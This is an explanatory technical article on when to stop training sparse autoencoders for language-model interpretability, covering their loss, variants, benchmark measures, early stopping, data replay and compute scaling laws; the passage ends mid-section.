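# Deciding when to stop training interpretability models whose training loss keeps improving

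## What are sparse autoencoders, and what does their training loss measure?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, to break that activity into parts that a person can interpret. Training lowers a loss, a number that is small when the SAE can rebuild the original activity from a handful of parts. The loss usually keeps falling for as long as training continues, and each extra day of training costs money. But the loss doesn't measure whether the parts are becoming easier to understand or more useful, which is what the people who train SAEs want. Researchers commonly train SAEs on hundreds of millions to billions of tokens (words or pieces of words). Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues observed in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (October 2026) that little work had yet tested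 whether SAEs need that much data.

### Why single neurons mix concepts

At each layer, a language model computes a list of numbers, called an activation vector, for every token of the text. The vector has 512 entries in Pythia-70M, a small open model studied in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023). In some parts of a network, each entry is the output of one neuron, but most neurons don't stand for a single concept. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), a study from the AI company Anthropic, describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic.

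The usual explanation is superposition. On this view, the model represents more features (concepts or properties of the text) than it has neurons, and each feature has a direction in the space of activation vectors, meaning a fixed pattern across many neurons. A 512-dimensional space can hold only 512 directions at right angles to one another, but far more that are nearly at right angles. Because these directions are not exactly at right angles, the features interfere with each other, but the interference is tolerable as long as few features are present on any one token.

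*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, November 2026), a survey of the field, still classes superposition as a hypothesis, because neurons can come to mix concepts for other reasons. Bricken and colleagues worked out one such case. Suppose four equally common features A, B, C and D never occur together, each predicts a different next token, and the model has one neuron that is either on or off. If the neuron fires only for A, the model gets A right and has to guess among three tokens otherwise, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If it fires for either A or B, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training therefore favours the mixed neuron even without superposition. Whatever the cause of the mixing, the useful unit seems to be a direction rather than a neuron, so researchers need a way to find the directions.

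### Encoding, decoding and the loss

An SAE rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set called the dictionary. Each unit of the SAE, called a latent, has one direction, and the number of latents is the SAE's width. For a layer of 512 neurons, Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs with widths from 512 to 131,072. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) trained SAEs with up to 16 million latents on GPT-4's activations, using 40 billion tokens. Many papers also call the latents "features", which blurs the distinction between what the SAE has learned and what the studied model represents.

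The standard version works in two steps. An encoder computes how active each latent is, and a decoder adds up the directions in those proportions:

$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e x + b_e)$$

$$\hat{x} = W_d f(x) + b_d$$

Here $x$ is the activation vector, $f_i(x)$ is the activation of latent $i$, and $\hat{x}$ is the reconstruction. Each row of $W_e$ is a pattern that the encoder detects. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so a latent's activation is zero when its pattern is absent. Each column $d_i$ of $W_d$ is the direction that latent $i$ adds to the reconstruction, and $b_e$ and $b_d$ are learned offsets. Older methods of dictionary learning search for the best combination of directions separately for each vector. Barez and colleagues point out that this does not scale to modern language models. The encoder replaces that search with a single prediction that takes little compute.

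Training adjusts all these weights to lower the average, over many activation vectors, of

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\, \lVert d_i \rVert_2$$

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty, weighted by the coefficient $\lambda$. The standard loss uses the L1 penalty, which adds up the sizes of the activations, as a substitute for counting the active latents. The count would be the ideal penalty, but it does not change when the weights change slightly, so it provides no gradient for training.

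That substitution has two side effects. First, halving every activation and doubling the length of every direction cuts a plain sum of activations in half without changing the reconstruction. Early SAEs prevented this by fixing all directions at length one. The training recipe in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) instead multiplies each activation by the length of its direction, as in the formula above. Second, the penalty also applies to latents that should be active, which makes their activations too small, an effect called shrinkage.

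A toy example with two-dimensional activation vectors shows the whole calculation. The activation vector is $x = (2.2, 1.6)$, and the SAE has three latents with unit directions $(1, 0)$, $(0, 1)$ and $(0.6, 0.8)$. The encoder rows are $(1, -0.75)$, $(-1, 1)$ and $(0, 1.25)$, each encoder offset is −0.1, and the decoder offset is zero.

| Latent | Row times $x$ | With offset | After ReLU | Contribution to $\hat{x}$ |
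|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | (0.90, 0) |
| 2 | −0.6 | −0.7 | 0 | (0, 0) |
| 3 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 1.9 | (1.14, 1.52) |

The reconstruction is $(2.04, 1.52)$. Its coordinates differ from the input's by 0.16 and 0.08, so the squared error is 0.0256 + 0.0064 = 0.032. The activations sum to 2.8, so with $\lambda = 0.5$ the penalty is 1.4. The loss is 0.032 + 1.4 = 1.432.

If the encoder offsets are zero instead, the activations become 1, 0 and 2, the reconstruction is exact, and the loss is 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. The SAE with nonzero offsets reconstructs the input less accurately but has the lower loss, which is an example of shrinkage. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the SAE with zero offsets has the lower loss, 0.300 against 0.312. Losses computed with different values of $\lambda$ are therefore not comparable, as Anthropic warned, and the loss cannot be used to choose $\lambda$. Anthropic's researchers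 chose the values of $\lambda$ that gave the most useful latents in later analysis.

The training loss doesn't measure meaning, so to learn whether a latent captures a feature, researchers have to look at the text on which it fires. One latent that Bricken and colleagues examined responds to Arabic script. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the latent is active, and 98% of those on which it is strongly active. The neuron that correlates best with this latent responds to a mixture of non-English languages, so anyone studying only neurons would have missed the Arabic feature.

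### TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs

Most later designs keep the decoder and change how the SAE enforces sparsity. The TopK SAE of Gao and colleagues keeps the k largest latents on each token and sets the rest to zero. It needs no sparsity penalty, so its main loss is the squared error.

BatchTopK, which Bussmann, Leask and Nanda introduced in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), applies the limit on active latents to a whole batch of tokens rather than to each token, so a hard token can use more latents than an easy one. In one of their SAEs, some tokens used a single latent and others used more than 80. After training, a fixed threshold replaces the batch limit, so the result for one token does not depend on the other tokens in the batch.

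*Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum et al., 2024) introduced JumpReLU SAEs. Each latent has its own learned threshold. Activations below the threshold are set to zero, and those above it are left unchanged. The sparsity penalty counts active latents directly. Because this count has no useful gradient, training uses an approximate one.

Matryoshka SAEs change the reconstruction term. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) uses nested dictionaries of increasing size. The first group of latents must reconstruct the activation vector on its own, then the first and second groups together, and so on, and the loss adds up all these errors. The early latents therefore tend to represent general concepts and the later ones more specific concepts. For its larger language model, the paper applies this nesting to BatchTopK SAEs.

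The training loss is a different quantity in each design. A TopK SAE's loss has one reconstruction error, a Matryoshka SAE's loss sums several, and a ReLU SAE's loss includes a sparsity penalty that TopK lacks. Comparisons between designs therefore need another measure, usually the reconstruction error at a given level of sparsity.

### L0, loss recovered and dead latents

The usual measure of sparsity is L0, the average number of latents active on a token. A lower L0 means sparser activations but less accurate reconstruction. When Anthropic raised $\lambda$ from 2 to 10 for SAEs with 131,072 latents on a one-layer model, L0 fell from about 100 to 20, and the reconstruction error, adjusted for the size of the activations, rose from 0.03 to 0.13.

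A small error in the activation vector can still matter a great deal to the model, or hardly at all. To find out, researchers put the reconstruction in place of the original vector, let the rest of the model run, and see how well it still predicts the next token. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, define the result, loss recovered, as

$$\frac{H^* - H_0}{H_{\text{orig}} - H_0}$$

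where $H_{\text{orig}}$ is the model's ordinary prediction loss, $H^*$ its loss with the reconstruction in place, and $H_0$ its loss when zeros replace the activations. A perfect reconstruction scores 1 and deletion scores 0. In the Anthropic runs with $\lambda$ at 2 and 10, the scores were 98.3% and 91.4%.

A high score on this scale can make a reconstruction seem better than it is, because deleting a layer's activations harms the model so much that even a poor reconstruction recovers most of the lost performance. The 16-million-latent SAE of Gao and colleagues scored 98.2%, but with it in place, GPT-4 predicted text only about as well as a model trained with a tenth as much computation.

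Some latents stop firing during training. Researchers commonly call a latent dead once it has not fired for 10 million tokens, though the threshold varies between papers. Dead latents use computation but contribute nothing. Gao and colleagues saw up to 90% of latents die without countermeasures. They reduced the share to 7% in their largest SAE by initializing the encoder as the transpose of the decoder and adding a small extra loss that trains dead latents to reconstruct the remaining error. An SAE's nominal width can therefore be well above the number of latents that still fire.

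### The eight SAEBench measures

Reconstruction error, L0 and loss recovered all concern how the SAE reconstructs activations. People who want to use the latents also need downstream measures, which score how well the SAE works for a particular use. The standard collection is SAEBench, by Karvonen and colleagues, which has eight measures. One is loss recovered, and the other seven test the latents.

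Automated interpretability tests whether a short description of a latent can be used to predict when it fires. A language model writes the description after reading passages that activate the latent. A language model acting as judge then uses the description to predict which of 14 new passages activate it. Ten of these passages are random, and four are chosen because they activate the latent. The score is the accuracy of these predictions over a sample of 1,000 latents that are not dead.

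In sparse probing, researchers first choose a concept, such as the language of a text or the profession of the person it describes. They then find the k latents whose activity differs most between texts with and without the concept, and train a simple classifier on those latents alone. When k = 1, the usual setting, high accuracy means that a single latent is nearly enough to detect the concept.

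Absorption occurs when a general latent fails to fire on some of its cases because a more specific latent covers them instead. The sparsity objective encourages this fault. For example, a latent for words that start with S may not fire on "short" because another latent represents that word. SAEBench measures absorption using first letters. A classifier trained on the original activation vectors provides a reference direction for "starts with S", and SAEBench measures the share of that direction that comes from latents other than the main ones for the letter. Published scores are usually one minus this share, so higher is better.

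Spurious correlation removal (SCR) starts with a classifier deliberately trained on texts about only male professors and female nurses, so it learns gender along with profession. Researchers then set the few latents most tied to gender to zero and test the classifier on a balanced set of texts. The score is the gain in accuracy on profession, divided by the gain from using a classifier trained on profession alone. If the SAE spreads gender over many latents, or mixes it with profession, removing a few will not help much.

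Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) extends the idea to several classes, such as professions, each with its own classifier. Zeroing the latents for "dentist" should damage the dentist classifier without affecting the others. The score is the average damage to the intended classifier minus the average damage to the rest. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, audited six of the evaluations in the suite and concluded that researchers should stop using SCR and TPP to judge SAEs.

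RAVEL, short for Resolving Attribute–Value Entanglements in Language Models, tests whether one fact about an entity can be changed without changing others. Researchers copy some latent activations from the token "Tokyo" to the token "Paris" and let the model continue. Ideally, the model places Paris in Japan but still gives French as the language spoken there. The score averages success at changing the intended attribute and at preserving the others.

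Unlearning is the closest of the eight to a practical safety task. The researchers pick latents that fire on texts about dangerous biology but rarely on Wikipedia articles, and force them to negative values whenever they fire. They then count how many questions on dangerous biology the model still answers correctly, and accept only settings that keep its accuracy on unrelated subjects, such as history and geography, above 99%. Both tests use only questions the unaltered model reliably gets right.

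Apart from loss recovered and automated interpretability, these scores all depend on labelled data for specific concepts. Most latents have no such label, so they cover only a small part of any dictionary. Karvonen and colleagues also advise against averaging the eight scores into one number, because different uses need different things from an SAE. Whether more training is worthwhile therefore depends on what the SAE is for.

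### The loss as a stand-in

An SAE can reconstruct activations with less error and fewer active latents without becoming more interpretable. Gao and colleagues and Karvonen and colleagues both describe an extreme case, in which an SAE has unlimited width and activates one latent per token. It could then store a separate direction for every activation vector it receives. Its reconstruction would be perfect and its L0 would be 1, but its dictionary would only list those vectors, with no structure to interpret. No real SAE comes close to this. Karvonen and colleagues call the trade-off between error and sparsity "necessary but not sufficient" for judging an SAE.

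Bricken and colleagues looked for a better metric that would show whether a method works, as test loss does in most machine-learning projects. They tried measuring the total information in the SAE and its data, on the theory that the best dictionary gives the shortest description. This measure did not track how interpretable the latents seemed, and some runs with hundreds of active latents per token scored better than much sparser ones. They ended up relying on reading latents by hand, the number of live latents and how often they fired, the reconstruction error, and toy models with known answers.

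By April 2024, Anthropic's interpretability team was using the loss to guide SAE training. In the absence of a gold standard, it was "a useful proxy" that let them treat training as an ordinary optimisation problem. They generally welcomed a change to the training recipe if it consistently lowered the loss by at least 1%, or if it made the recipe simpler at about the same loss. But the loss can fail to reflect large differences between SAEs. The team's *Circuits Updates*, which they asked readers to treat like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting, report that training for twice as long with half as many latents sometimes changed both parts of the loss by less than 1% while reducing L0, the average number of latents active per token, by 30%.

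Anthropic gives two caveats about this way of working in the same document. In describing the training recipe, it says that the work aimed to lower the loss and did not address "loss not being the ultimate objective we care about". At the end of a study of how to spend computation on SAEs, it recommends that people keep inspecting latents directly, because the relationship between the loss and the usefulness of what an SAE learns is "imperfect and may break down at sufficient scale". It does not say at what width or training length that might happen.

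## Why does the loss keep falling, and why does a validation set not say when to stop?

Early stopping is the standard way to decide when to stop training a network. Researchers hold back some data, measure the error on it during training, and stop when that error starts to rise. This guards against overfitting, in which a network learns patterns in its training examples that do not carry over to new ones. Overfitting mostly comes from training on the same examples many times. SAE training usually avoids this repetition, so the error on held-back data may never rise.

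### Classical early stopping

Prechelt's *Early Stopping* describes the textbook method, which splits the data into a training set and a validation set, for example two to one. The model trains only on the training set, and its error on the validation set is measured every few epochs (an epoch is one pass through the training set). Training stops as soon as the validation error is higher than at the previous check, and the weights from that previous check are kept. In the idealised case, training error falls throughout, while validation error falls to a minimum and then rises.

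Real validation curves are bumpier than idealized ones. One of Prechelt's networks went through 16 local minima in validation error before severe overfitting began at about epoch 400. The lowest was at epoch 205. Training to epoch 400 to find it took about seven times as long as stopping just after a deep minimum at epoch 45, and lowered the validation error by 1.1%.

Prechelt therefore compared 14 stopping criteria. One group of them uses the generalisation loss,

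$$GL(t) = 100\left(\frac{E_{va}(t)}{E_{opt}(t)} - 1\right)$$

where $E_{va}(t)$ is the validation error after epoch $t$ and $E_{opt}(t)$ is the lowest validation error so far. If the lowest error was 9.40 and the current one is 9.59, the generalisation loss is 2.0%, and a criterion with a threshold of 1% would stop the run. Other criteria wait for several rises in a row, or tolerate a larger rise while the training error is still falling fast. Over 1,296 training runs, the slowest criteria gave about 4% lower test error than the fastest and took about four times as long. Amari, Murata and colleagues showed in theory that, with very many training examples, early stopping gains little even for someone who knows the best moment to stop.

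The datasets in Prechelt's *Automatic Early Stopping Using Cross Validation* (1998) were small, with 214 to 7,200 examples each. Prechelt trained on half of each dataset for up to 3,000 epochs, so a network could see each training example 3,000 times.

### Training on each activation once

SAE training, by contrast, often doesn't reuse data. Bricken and colleagues ran their one-layer language model on 40 million passages, took 250 activation vectors from each, and shuffled the resulting 10 billion vectors. They then trained their SAEs for 1 million steps on batches of 8,192, which used just over 8 billion of the vectors, each only once.

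In such a run, the training loss is already close to a held-out loss. Write $\theta_t$ for the SAE's weights after $t$ steps. The next batch had no influence on $\theta_t$, so if researchers record the loss on that batch before updating the weights, its expected value is the loss on new data:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathcal{L}(\theta_t;\ \text{batch}_{t+1})\big] = \mathcal{L}_{\text{new}}(\theta_t)$$

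Validation loss estimates almost the same quantity as training loss, so the two curves show little of the gap that would reveal overfitting. The two quantities differ slightly because vectors from the same passage resemble each other and web text contains duplicates. A fixed validation set is still useful for comparing two SAEs, because it is less noisy than changing batches.

The loss can still rise for reasons other than overfitting. In Anthropic's 2024 recipe, the sparsity coefficient $\lambda$ increases from zero to its final value over the first 5% of training, so the loss function changes during that period. Bricken and colleagues periodically gave dead latents new starting directions, which caused sudden spikes in the loss. A rule that stops training at the first rise could end either run for one of these reasons.

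Some SAE researchers do repeat data. Cunningham and colleagues mostly trained on 5 to 50 million stored vectors for one to three epochs. Gao and colleagues trained their baseline ReLU SAEs for eight epochs of 6.4 billion tokens. Both used far more data and far fewer passes than a run that makes 3,000 passes over a few thousand examples.

### Rare features and the slow fall

One-pass training explains why the held-out loss doesn't turn upward. It probably keeps falling because some features are very rare. Bricken and colleagues hypothesised that language models represent many features with widely varying frequencies, and that SAEs have more trouble finding the rare ones because they see fewer examples of them. When they widened their SAEs, they found more latents, including rarer ones, which suggested that they had not yet found all the features of even a one-layer model.

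The expected number of times that an SAE sees a feature is the feature's frequency multiplied by the number of tokens:

| Feature occurs once in | 5 million tokens | 50 million tokens | 500 million tokens | 8 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 tokens | 50 | 500 | 5,000 | 80,000 |
| 10 million tokens | 0.5 | 5 | 50 | 800 |
| 1 billion tokens | 0.005 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 8 |

If tokens were independent, a feature with frequency $p$ would be missing from $U$ tokens with probability $(1-p)^U$. For a feature that occurs once in 10 million tokens, that probability is 61% for 5 million tokens, 0.7% for 50 million, and practically zero for 500 million. Real features often come in bursts, which makes them more likely to be missing. If this feature always appears ten times in a row, it has one burst per 100 million tokens on average, and the chance that 50 million tokens contain none is again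 61%.

One example of a feature is probably not enough for a model to learn it. With batches of 4,096 tokens, a run of 500 million tokens takes about 122,000 steps. A feature that occurs once in 10 million tokens would appear in at most about 50 of them.

A toy calculation shows how this could produce a long, slow decline. Suppose that an SAE needs 50 examples to learn a feature, and that every unlearned feature adds the same error to each token on which it occurs. The SAE then learns features that occur once in 100,000 tokens by 5 million tokens, once in a million by 50 million, and once in 10 million by 500 million. Learning a feature in one group lowers the average loss by a tenth as much as learning one in the group before. If each group has three times as many features as the one before, each tenfold increase in training length lowers the loss by 30% as much as the last, for example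 by 0.010, then 0.003, then 0.0009. The loss never quite stops falling, so "convergence" depends on the chosen tolerance, as it did for Gao and colleagues. The curve is roughly a power law, which researchers also fit to loss against compute.

The real decline probably has other causes too. An SAE can keep refining its latents for common features, and the loss curve alone can't distinguish that from learning rare ones. Latents that rarely fire also don't always capture rare features. In one of their SAEs, Bricken and colleagues found a cluster of latents that fired about once in 10 million tokens. Almost none of the latents in such clusters were interpretable, and longer training made more of them stop firing.

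### The late drop from learning-rate decay

The shape of the curve also depends on the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the weights. Each batch gives only a noisy estimate of the best direction, so with a high learning rate the weights keep overshooting. Researchers often picture a river valley, in which training makes lasting progress along the river while bouncing between the steep sides. *Neural Thermodynamic Laws for Large Language Model Training* (2025) uses a two-dimensional model of the valley:

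$$\ell(x, y) = c(y) + \tfrac{1}{2}a(y)x^2$$

Here $y$ is the position along the river, $x$ is the distance from the valley floor, and $c(y)$ is the part of the loss that falls with lasting progress. The second term is the extra loss from bouncing. With a small learning rate $\eta$ and gradient noise of variance $\sigma^2$, each update multiplies $x$ by $1 - \eta a$ and adds noise of variance $\eta^2\sigma^2$. The variance of $x$ settles at about $\eta\sigma^2/(2a)$, which makes the average extra loss about $\eta\sigma^2/4$. This extra loss is proportional to the learning rate, so it disappears as the rate falls to zero.

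Suppose bouncing adds 0.05 to the loss, and the lasting part falls from 1.00 to 0.99 over the last fifth of a run. If the learning rate falls to zero over that period, the measured loss drops from 1.05 to 0.99, but only 0.01 of that 0.06 drop is new progress. Someone watching the loss might stop too soon because the curve is nearly flat before the decay, or might see the steep drop and conclude that the network has started learning faster and should train for longer.

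Language-model training shows this pattern. *Through the River* (2025) reports that the loss stays fairly flat while the learning rate is constant and drops sharply once the rate begins to decay, which makes the final quality hard to forecast. *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) reports that improvement instead slows towards the end with a cosine schedule, which lowers the rate gradually over most of the run. *Universal Dynamics of Warmup Stable Decay* (2026) found a similar valley shape and a steady descent during decay in both a convolutional network and a language model.

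For SAEs, the evidence on learning-rate decay is mixed. Anthropic's 2024 recipe lowers the learning rate to zero over the last 20% of training (40,000 of the default 200,000 steps). But Bricken and colleagues had tried lowering the rate during training and saw no further gain. Gao and colleagues found that decay did not consistently reduce the tokens needed for convergence, but they also used a running average of the weights, which smooths out some of the bouncing, and batches of 131,072 tokens, which make the gradients less noisy. Either could have left less noise for decay to remove. They did notice, anecdotally, that decay reduced the number of dead latents in SAEs not trained to convergence.

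When a schedule includes decay, a checkpoint from the middle of a long run still carries extra loss from the high learning rate, which a finished shorter run does not. A fair comparison of training lengths therefore needs runs that have each completed their decay. *ScheduleFree+* (2026) notes that a run with a constant learning rate can stop early if it ends with a linear decay to zero, which typically takes 10% of training. Researchers can therefore copy the SAE at several points in one constant-rate run, decay each copy, and compare the results while the main run continues. This uses less compute than training a separate run for each length.

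### Replaying stored activations

A longer run does not necessarily need more data. In one-pass training, the total number of activations that an SAE sees, $N$, equals the number of different ones, $U$. In *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data*, Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov (2026) separated the two by storing $U$ activations in a buffer and replaying them until the SAE had seen $N$.

In their main experiment, they trained 96 BatchTopK SAEs on layer 15 of Llama-3.1 8B, with an average of 32 active latents per token. They used every combination of four widths, three values of $N$ (128 million, 640 million and 1.28 billion) and eight buffer sizes, from $N/128$ (128 passes) to $N$ (one pass). They scored each SAE on a million held-out tokens by explained variance (EV), the share of the variation in activations that the SAE reproduces.

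Very small buffers did badly. With $N$ at 128 million and 16,000 latents, a buffer of 1 million activations gave an EV of 0.580, against 0.639 with entirely fresh data. But as buffers grew, EV soon reached a plateau, which the researchers defined as coming within 0.005 of the best score for that width and $N$. At 1.28 billion activations seen, storing them all would take 9.54 TiB, and the smallest buffers on the plateau needed far less:

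| Width | Best EV | Smallest buffer on the plateau | Passes | Storage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16,000 | 0.653 | 20 million | 64 | 153 GiB |
| 32,000 | 0.681 | 40 million | 32 | 305 GiB |
| 64,000 | 0.703 | 80 million | 16 | 610 GiB |
| 128,000 | 0.720 | 160 million | 8 | 1.19 TiB |

The required buffer doubles when the width doubles, at roughly 1,250 different activations per latent. It hardly depends on $N$ once $N$ is large enough. For the three smaller widths, the same buffer sizes were enough at $N$ = 640 million. Across the experiment, replay cut storage by a factor of 8 to 64.

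To describe the trade-off, Koriagin and colleagues adapted a scaling law for language models trained on limited text. It converts replayed data into an equivalent amount of fresh data. If $R = N/U - 1$ is the number of repeats after the first pass, the effective number of activations is

$$N_{\text{eff}} = U\left[1 + R^*\left(1 - e^{-R/R^*}\right)\right]$$

The first few repeats count almost as much as fresh data, and later ones count for less and less. $R^*$ sets how quickly their value fades. However long the replay, $N_{\text{eff}}$ cannot exceed $U(1 + R^*)$. For a dictionary of width $D$, the law then predicts

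$$EV = E_\infty - A D^{-\alpha} - B N_{\text{eff}}^{-\beta}, \qquad R^* = cD^{-\gamma}$$

The second term is the penalty for limited width, and the third is the penalty for limited data. The fitted constants are $E_\infty = 0.760$, $A = 0.328$, $\alpha = 0.486$, $B = 0.440$, $\beta = 0.477$, $c = 103.3$ and $\gamma = 0.526$. With these constants, the formula matches the reported scores when $D$ is in thousands and $N_{\text{eff}}$ is in millions.

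$R^*$ is about 24 for 16,000 latents, so replaying a buffer can never help more than fresh data about 25 times its size. For 128,000 latents, $R^*$ is about 8 and the limit is about 9 times. Replaying 20 million activations 64 times with the smaller dictionary gives an $N_{\text{eff}}$ of about 466 million, compared with 1.28 billion if every activation were fresh. The predicted reduction in EV is still only 0.009, because the data term is already small.

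The actual penalty was at most 0.005, so here the law gives a larger buffer than the experiment does. This happened in six of the 12 combinations of width and $N$. The law's typical error is 0.0048, almost as large as the tolerance that defines the plateau, so it is a rough guide to buffer size. A short trial with several buffer sizes is safer.

The savings also depend on the tolerance. At 640 million activations seen, halving the tolerance to 0.0025 doubled the required buffer for three of the four widths, and the saving for the widest SAE fell from 8-fold to 4-fold. The plateau also appeared in other layers, in three Qwen3 models, and with TopK and JumpReLU SAEs. It appeared with Python code and mathematical text too, although mathematical text needed a buffer twice as large as code did. Each result in the main experiment comes from a single run, so the random variation between runs is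 unknown.

Replay reduces the computation needed for a long run but not the number of SAE updates. If computing an activation takes three times as much computation as training the SAE on it, storing 20 million activations and replaying them 64 times cuts total computation by a factor of about 3.8. The researchers did not measure running time.

A plateau in EV may also hide a loss of rare features. A feature that occurs once in 10 million tokens would appear about 128 times in 1.28 billion activations, whether the data is fresh or replayed. Fresh data would provide 128 different examples, while a buffer of 20 million would contain about two, each shown 64 times, and has a 14% chance of containing none. Such a feature is too rare to affect EV noticeably. The most relevant evidence comes from Ghosh and colleagues, who used each activation once and found that latents kept becoming more reproducible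 with more data after reconstruction had nearly levelled off. Koriagin and colleagues did not measure reproducibility, so it is unclear whether replay would bring the same benefit.

They ran four other measures from SAEBench on 24 of the SAEs. Reconstruction error and sparse probing gave little reason to prefer a larger buffer. Automated interpretability scores came close to their best only with buffers two to four times larger than EV required, though the differences were small. Absorption got worse with larger buffers at two of the three widths.

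### Whether overfitting returns

Overfitting could return if the buffer is small enough. With a buffer of 1 million activations, a dictionary of 64,000 latents has only about 16 different activations per latent, so it could start to fit individual vectors. Bricken and colleagues describe earlier work in which toy models, trained on many repetitions of a finite dataset, memorised small datasets but learned general features from large ones. They also advised against repeating data when training SAEs and listed repeated epochs among the causes of dead latents, but gave no figures. Koriagin and colleagues used an extra loss to revive dead latents, which may partly explain why repetition did less harm in their runs.

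The low scores of the smallest buffers fit this account, but they would also be low if the buffers lacked many features. One hint of overfitting is that 64,000 latents scored 0.004 higher than 32,000 with 128 million fresh activations, but 0.001 lower with a buffer of 1 million. That difference is too small to be strong evidence from single runs.

Extra passes show no sign of harm with larger buffers. With 16,000 latents and a buffer of 20 million, EV was on the plateau after both 32 and 64 passes. Given the reported ranges, the extra 32 passes could have lowered EV by at most about 0.004.

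We can't settle the question with the fitted law, because in its formula extra passes never reduce $N_{\text{eff}}$. Koriagin and colleagues report the held-out score at the end of each run, but not how it changed from pass to pass. As replay continues, the held-out loss should level off if the buffer's only problem is missing features, but should eventually rise, as in Prechelt's idealised picture, if the SAE is fitting individual stored vectors. Anyone who replays a small buffer therefore has a reason to watch a validation set again. If the held-out loss rises, a larger buffer is likely to help more than stopping earlier.

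## How do scaling laws divide compute between width and training length?

If the loss on fresh data keeps falling, the benefit of a longer run has to be weighed against other uses of the same compute. For an SAE, the main alternative is more width. In 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI both used scaling laws, a tool from language-model training. A scaling law is a formula fitted to many runs of different sizes and used to plan larger ones. Scaling laws can help split a fixed compute budget between width and training length, but they don't determine how large the budget should be.

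### What width and length cost

With activation vectors of length $d$ and $n$ latents, the encoder needs about $2dn$ arithmetic operations per vector. Training on $N$ vectors costs

$$C \approx c\,d\,n\,N$$

where $c$ is about 12 if every matrix multiplication runs in full. Most latents are zero on any given token, and Gao and colleagues wrote software that skips the multiplications by zero, which saves up to a factor of six. The encoder still has to compute every latent to find out which ones are active, so the cost remains proportional to width times length. Doubling either one doubles it.

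This formula leaves out the compute needed to run the studied model and produce the activations. Running the first half of an 8-billion-parameter model takes very roughly 8 billion operations per token. Training an SAE on its 4,096-entry vectors takes about 0.8 billion operations per token with 16,000 latents and 6.3 billion with 128,000. If each activation serves one SAE once, this eightfold increase in width raises total compute by a factor of only about 1.6, much less than the formula suggests, while training eight times longer still raises it eightfold. The formula becomes accurate when researchers store and reuse activations, or train many SAEs on the same ones.

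### Finding the best split

To find the best split, researchers train SAEs at many combinations of width and training length. They group the runs by compute and note the lowest loss in each group. Joining these lowest points gives the compute-optimal curve.

The replay experiment of Koriagin and colleagues can serve as a small sweep, although they designed it to study storage. The table gives the best explained variance (EV) for each width and training length, with compute in brackets as a multiple of the lowest amount.

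| Width | 128 million activations | 640 million | 1.28 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16,000 | 0.639 (1) | 0.652 (5) | 0.653 (10) |
| 32,000 | 0.661 (2) | 0.680 (10) | 0.681 (20) |
| 64,000 | 0.665 (4) | 0.700 (20) | 0.703 (40) |
| 128,000 | 0.673 (8) | 0.711 (40) | 0.720 (80) |

With 10 units of compute, an SAE with 32,000 latents scores 0.680, and one with 16,000 latents trained for twice as long scores 0.653. The wider SAE's lead shrinks from 0.027 to 0.019 at 20 units and 0.008 at 40. Training a narrow SAE can waste a lot of compute, since the 16,000-latent SAE scores lower with 10 units than the 32,000-latent SAE does with 2. Too much width also wastes compute. An SAE with 128,000 latents scores 0.673 with 8 units, below the 0.680 that the 32,000-latent SAE scores with 10. These scores are close, so the best split for a budget of that size probably lies between the two widths, near 64,000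 latents and 300 million activations, or roughly 5,000 activations per latent.

The scaling law that Koriagin and colleagues fitted gives a more general answer. With fresh data, the shortfall in EV is $AD^{-\alpha} + BN^{-\beta}$, where $D$ is the width. If the product $DN$ is fixed, the shortfall is smallest when

$$\alpha A D^{-\alpha} = \beta B N^{-\beta}$$

At this point, a 1% increase in width and a 1% increase in length would raise EV by the same amount. Solving for both quantities gives

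$$D \propto C^{\beta/(\alpha+\beta)} = C^{0.495}, \qquad N \propto C^{\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)} = C^{0.505}$$

Compute splits almost evenly between width and training length. When the budget grows tenfold, the number of latents should grow by a factor of 3.1 and the number of activations by a factor of 3.2. The fitted constants give a best length of about 2,000 activations per latent, which is shorter than one would infer from the runs.

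The law probably overestimates how well wide SAEs do in short runs, because in it extra data helps every width equally. Under the law, going from 640 million to 1.28 billion activations adds 0.006 to EV at any width. In the experiment, it added 0.001 with 16,000 latents and 0.009 with 128,000. Koriagin and colleagues found that a law fitted to the three smaller widths predicted the widest SAE well at 1.28 billion activations but less well in shorter runs. The near-even split is therefore more reliable than the exact number of activations per latent. All these runs used the same peak learning rate, which may not suit every width.

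### Anthropic's 34-million-latent SAE

In its first sweep, described in April 2024, Anthropic trained SAEs with many widths and training lengths on one layer of a four-layer language model, keeping the other settings fixed. The loss was the squared error plus five times the L1 penalty. Anthropic found similar trends when it weighted the two terms differently or replaced the L1 penalty with L0.

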